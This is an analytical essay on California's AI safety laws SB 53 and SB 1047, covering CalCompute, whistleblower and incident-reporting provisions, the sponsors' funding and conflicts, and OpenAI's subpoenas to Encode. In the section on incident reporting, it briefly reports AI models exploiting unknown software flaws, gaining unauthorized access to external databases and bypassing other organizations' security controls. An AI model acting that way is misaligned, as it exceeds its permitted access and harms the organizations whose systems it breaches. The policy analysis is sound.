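National politics had also shifted. On 1 July the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's budget bill. Encode AI (2025) says it led five open letters against the ban on behalf of more than 150 organizations. Revanur adds that new models which reason at length before answering had made legislators in Sacramento more anxious.

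She concedes that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory", but argues that SB 1047 made it possible by building a coalition, getting legislators used to the idea and prompting Newsom to convene a working group of experts. She is probably right, but her argument supports the first campaign more than the second, and the veto, rather than the campaign's success, produced the working group.

### What happened to CalCompute

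CalCompute is the provision closest to Economic Security California Action's agenda, although public accounts of the drafting do not establish who first proposed it. By the time of the veto, SB 1047 called for planning a public computing cluster rather than commissioning one, and SB 53 kept that weaker version. The planning consortium must report by 1 January 2027 on what a cluster would cost, who should run it and who could use it.

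Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) promised more, saying the bill would give researchers, startups and public bodies the computing power they lacked. Two weeks later, in the group's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), Olle welcomed "the creation of a public option for computing power", but the law does not create one. Even the planning starts only if the Legislature funds it, though the university may accept private donations if it becomes the host. Neither Olle's statements nor the governor's announcement named a budget, and it is unclear whether the state provided any money in 2026 or how far the consortium has progressed. The group nominally kept its main provision through two campaigns, but it may have won little more than a study.

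### Was it a good bargain?

In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press argued that SB 53 gave whistleblowers only an illusion of protection. Two early supporters of the bill, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, told the outlet they regretted the late changes. The outlet was right that the law leaves out contractors, who often outnumber employees at AI companies, and most employees outside safety roles. Luskin (2025), writing for Tech Policy Press, also thought the law fell short, but she called it a step forward for recognizing that employees need a secure way to report their concerns.

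The outlet's claim that employees are protected only after harm has occurred seems to be wrong. According to the September analysis, safety staff are protected if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Nobody has to be hurt first, and the employee does not have to prove that the harm will occur. The outlet apparently confused this test with the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death or injury. Other employees have some protection too. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of the law. An engineer outside the safety team would therefore probably be protected when reporting that a company had broken its own framework, but less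 so when reporting a danger that broke no rule.

The concession on incident reporting looks worse. Under the July text, developers would have had to report any theft of model weights, and any loss of control that damaged property. The final law covers these events only if they kill or injure someone or amount to a catastrophe. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, said that AI models had since exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to external databases. Such break-ins can be serious without injuring anyone, so a developer might not have to tell the state about them.

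The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step, but says California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, co-led Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic. Another, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These ties make their praise for the law's approach unsurprising and their worry about incident reporting more persuasive.

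OpenAI pointed to a similar gap in August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, such as a model bypassing another organization's security controls in a way that could expose confidential information. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought safety might be only part of OpenAI's motive, but the gap exists whatever the motive. If even a company that lobbied against SB 53 now finds it too narrow, the sponsors' critics were right that it left out something important.

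The sponsors may not have been able to get more in 2025. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that SB 53 was probably the strongest bill Newsom would have signed at the time, and that other states could build on it. Illinois's legislature has since done so by passing a bill that requires audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois with California and New York as the states that have enacted laws on frontier AI, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

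New York fits her argument less well. According to the San Francisco Public Press, OpenAI and an industry-backed political group lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to align the state's stricter bill with SB 53. Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with language taken almost word for word from the California law. The bill's authors kept some of their stronger provisions, but SB 53 had given the industry a moderate alternative to lobby for.

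### Strengthening the law

Shortly after the signing, Wiener said he had no plans to update SB 53. Revanur acknowledged that the law would not be enough as a federal standard, and said Encode was fighting attempts in Congress to override state laws partly because it did not want a federal law that merely copied California's. She wants more resources for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In California, she worries about whether the agencies enforcing SB 53 have enough experts and can keep the companies' sensitive information secure.

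*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two more laws that California has passed on AI audits. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, will require AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards starting in 2029. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. It is unclear what position SB 53's sponsors took on either bill.

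Newsom has moved closer to the sponsors' original position. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend policies by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting. SB 1047, the sponsors' bill from two years earlier, would have required annual audits and a shutdown capability. A new bill would normally take effect no earlier than the January after it passed, unless two-thirds of legislators agreed to treat it as urgent.

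The state has also published little evidence so far about how SB 53 is working. Starting 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature anonymized summaries of incidents, and the attorney general must send similar reports on whistleblowers. By that date, the technology department must give its first advice on which developers the law should cover.

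## Who paid the sponsors, and how independent were they?

Most of the sponsors' traceable funding came from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has funded work on AI risk for years. He has given much of that money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for him and a few other donors to make. The fund's public list includes three of the four sponsors, as well as CAIS, the research charity behind the Action Fund.

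| Recipient | Donor | Grants found |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS (the charity) | Open Philanthropy | About $12.5 million by October 2023 |
| CAIS (the charity) | Jaan Tallinn | About $3.7 million, 2023–2025 |
| CAIS Action Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $420,000 (2023), $2.6 million (2024), $772,000 (2025) |
| Encode | Jaan Tallinn | $50,000 (2024), $516,000 (2025) |
| Secure AI Project | Jaan Tallinn | $383,000 (2025) |
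| Economic Security California Action | Unknown | None |

These figures are a minimum, because American advocacy groups generally do not have to name their donors publicly. It is unclear what share of each group's budget the grants covered. For Encode it may have been large, since the group had only three full-time employees in October 2025. It is also unclear whether any of the four groups refuses money from AI companies.

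Economic Security California Action does not appear in the fund's grant rounds from 2021 to 2026. That fits the view of Scott Alexander, who supported SB 1047 and joked on Astral Codex Ten that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy".

### Open Philanthropy and CAIS

Critics of SB 1047 focused more on Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Beckstead once worked. In 2024 the news site Pirate Wires put Open Philanthropy's support for CAIS at around $10 million, but the total was about $12.5 million. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) lists four grants: $5.2 million and $4.0 million for general support, $1.4 million for a philosophy fellowship and research prizes, and a final $1.9 million, which Pirate Wires probably left out.

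All four grants went to CAIS, a charity that tax law allows to do only limited lobbying. None went to the Action Fund, which did the lobbying. But Hendrycks ran CAIS and also campaigned for the bill, so the grants helped one of the bill's main advocates.

Open Philanthropy made its last grant to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) a month after Wiener put forward his intent bill and four months before he introduced SB 1047. *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) describes the grant as about a year of operating support. The money could have lasted through most of the campaign, but Open Philanthropy had little influence over what CAIS did next because it had already decided to stop funding the group.

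### One donor, many voices

Tallinn also funded the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, whose surveys found strong support for SB 1047, giving it $442,000 in 2024 and $1.6 million in 2025. This is another reason to prefer the poll it designed with Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill, to the ones it designed alone. In 2024 Tallinn also gave $200,000 to 80,000 Hours, the careers nonprofit that interviewed Calvin and Revanur at length.

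None of this shows that he directed either bill. The grants to the sponsors were for general support, and people like Hendrycks had worried about AI for years. The more reasonable concern is that a legislator could have mistaken the sponsors, the pollster and the friendly media for separate sources of support, when they shared a donor and the sponsors also shared staff.

### Did Hendrycks stand to profit from SB 1047?

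In July 2024, while the Assembly was considering SB 1047, Gray Swan, a company Hendrycks co-founded, announced its public launch. Its first products were Shade, a tool that tests AI models for weaknesses, and Cygnet, a language model designed to resist misuse. It had won a contract worth about £129,000 to do safety and cybersecurity work for the British government.

Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, argued that Hendrycks could make money from a market his own lobbying had created. SB 1047 would have made developers hire outside auditors, and Gray Swan sold the kind of testing an auditor might want to see. An early version of the article also said the state's new regulator could choose the auditors, which would have made the conflict look much worse. Pirate Wires corrected this because the bill left the choice to developers.

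Hendrycks replied that the audits would resemble those of an accounting firm like PwC, and would check whether a company had done what it said it would, rather than whether its testing was good enough. He said Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits and that, as an adviser, he was not involved in any such work. Gorrell pointed out that the company's website called Hendrycks "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", and that an auditor would still need data from a tool like Shade.

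Hendrycks was right about the audits, which were meant to check compliance with the bill, but this did not remove the conflict of interest, as Gorrell pointed out. A law that required more safety testing would probably have increased demand for testing tools. The gains would probably have been small, because the bill covered so few models that there would have been few customers, and the largest already had their own testing teams. The audits also became mandatory only when the Assembly privacy committee rewrote the bill in June, so it is hard to believe that Hendrycks had designed the bill to help his company.

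Hendrycks later gave up his shares in Gray Swan. Astral Codex Ten first reported that he had given away about $20 million in AI company equity, then corrected this in a footnote. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was equity in Elon Musk's xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down. Giving up the shares removed his financial interest in Gray Swan while the bill was still contested, but he did it only after critics had noticed the stake. He would have done better to disclose it himself when he began campaigning.

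### Did the bills favour the largest companies?

The thresholds in both bills make it unlikely that they were attempts at regulatory capture, in which big companies use the law to keep smaller competitors out. Some opponents made that accusation against SB 1047, but it exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies can easily afford to write a safety framework, and smaller rivals have fewer duties under the law than Google does.

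The companies also did not act as if the bills would benefit them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although xAI supported it. In 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice on AI. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports Calvin's view that this could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key requirements. Startups were less likely to have such agreements, so OpenAI's proposal would have favoured established companies more than the sponsors' text did.

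Tallinn, the sponsors' largest known donor, did have a financial interest in a company that SB 53 might help slightly. He led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and the law probably required more of Anthropic's less careful rivals than of Anthropic itself. But he was paying for work on AI risk long before Anthropic existed, and the law binds Anthropic too. His investment is a good reason for the sponsors to be open about where their money comes from, but it is weak evidence that they wrote the bills for Anthropic's benefit.

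### Was Elon Musk behind OpenAI's critics?

OpenAI's suspicions about Encode grew out of a lawsuit. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with its leaders, had sued the company and asked the court to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit business. On 27 December 2024, Encode asked to file an amicus brief, which lets someone outside a case advise the court. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) supported only the part of Musk's request that concerned the restructuring. In its press release, Encode (2024) said the restructuring would undermine OpenAI's commitment to public safety.

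The court accepted the brief, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Ex OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v*. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as saying it was "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had been created.

In early August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, OpenAI served two subpoenas. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that one was addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

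Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the subpoena's nine requests for documents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI who received $200,000 from Tallinn in 2024, reproduced them in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. Five concerned possible links with Musk, and some of these also named Meta and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. A sixth concerned attempts to buy OpenAI, including a bid from February 2025. The other three had no such limit:

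- documents showing everyone who had funded Encode, with dates and amounts
- everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance and any change to it
- "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI"

Calvin refused to hand over his private communications. He says he sent OpenAI a written objection and never heard back. He kept most of the details private until Newsom had signed SB 53, because he did not want the bill to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI.

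On 10 October he published his account on X. He said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it, and that OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He conceded that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith when it asked Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk, but he objected to the demand for his messages to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

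Kwon replied that Encode had joined the case on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was involved. He said that subpoenas are routine in litigation and that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only commented on how it fitted with other standards. He added that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that OpenAI had been told someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

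Kwon had a point about legal drafting, but it does not explain how SB 53 related to the lawsuit. The request covered everything Encode had written about the bill, whether or not it involved Musk. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, also disputed the claim that the subpoena was routine. He said that nonprofits often file amicus briefs without becoming parties to a case, that companies very rarely subpoena them for doing so, and that Encode's brief included information about its funding. Page is not neutral, since he had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups to oppose the restructuring.

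OpenAI also subpoenaed nonprofits other than Encode. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven that had received subpoenas. Page named three that had filed no brief in the case: the Midas Project, Eko and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Like Encode, they had criticized OpenAI's restructuring. Kwon said that the Midas Project had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, but many people in AI safety opposed it for their own reasons.

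The subpoenas were plainly too broad, but it is less clear whether OpenAI meant to frighten its critics. Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had covered similar cases for 20 years and never seen a company behave like this. He suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. This could explain how the requests came to be written, but it does not excuse Kwon, who had time to read them and still defended them.

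Nobody has published evidence that Musk paid for Encode's work. CAIS was the sponsor with clear ties to him, through Hendrycks's role as an adviser to xAI, but its Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53. OpenAI could have found a different common donor, Tallinn, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list. He had supported Encode, the Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Tallinn had also invested in Anthropic, so Kwon's question about competitors was less absurd than Calvin's supporters made it sound, but OpenAI did not need Calvin's private messages to ask it.

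No court appears to have ruled on whether the subpoenas to Encode and Calvin were proper. Calvin says a magistrate judge criticized OpenAI's conduct more generally in gathering evidence for Musk's lawsuit. Kwon said in October that the evidence-gathering stage had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict did not confirm OpenAI's theory about Encode.

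### From the Legislature to Encode

Encode also had a tie to Wiener's office. Seve Christian, the lead staffer on SB 53, helped Wiener negotiate with Encode and later went to work for the group. According to Encode's staff page, Christian had by then worked in the Legislature for seven years.

Christian's move to Encode shows how close the two sides were and gave Encode someone who knows how the bill's compromises came about. It does not show that the prospect of a job affected the text. That would depend on when Christian and Encode first discussed one, and the staff page gives no dates. The final bill is also poor evidence of favouritism, since the September amendments cut provisions Encode had wanted.
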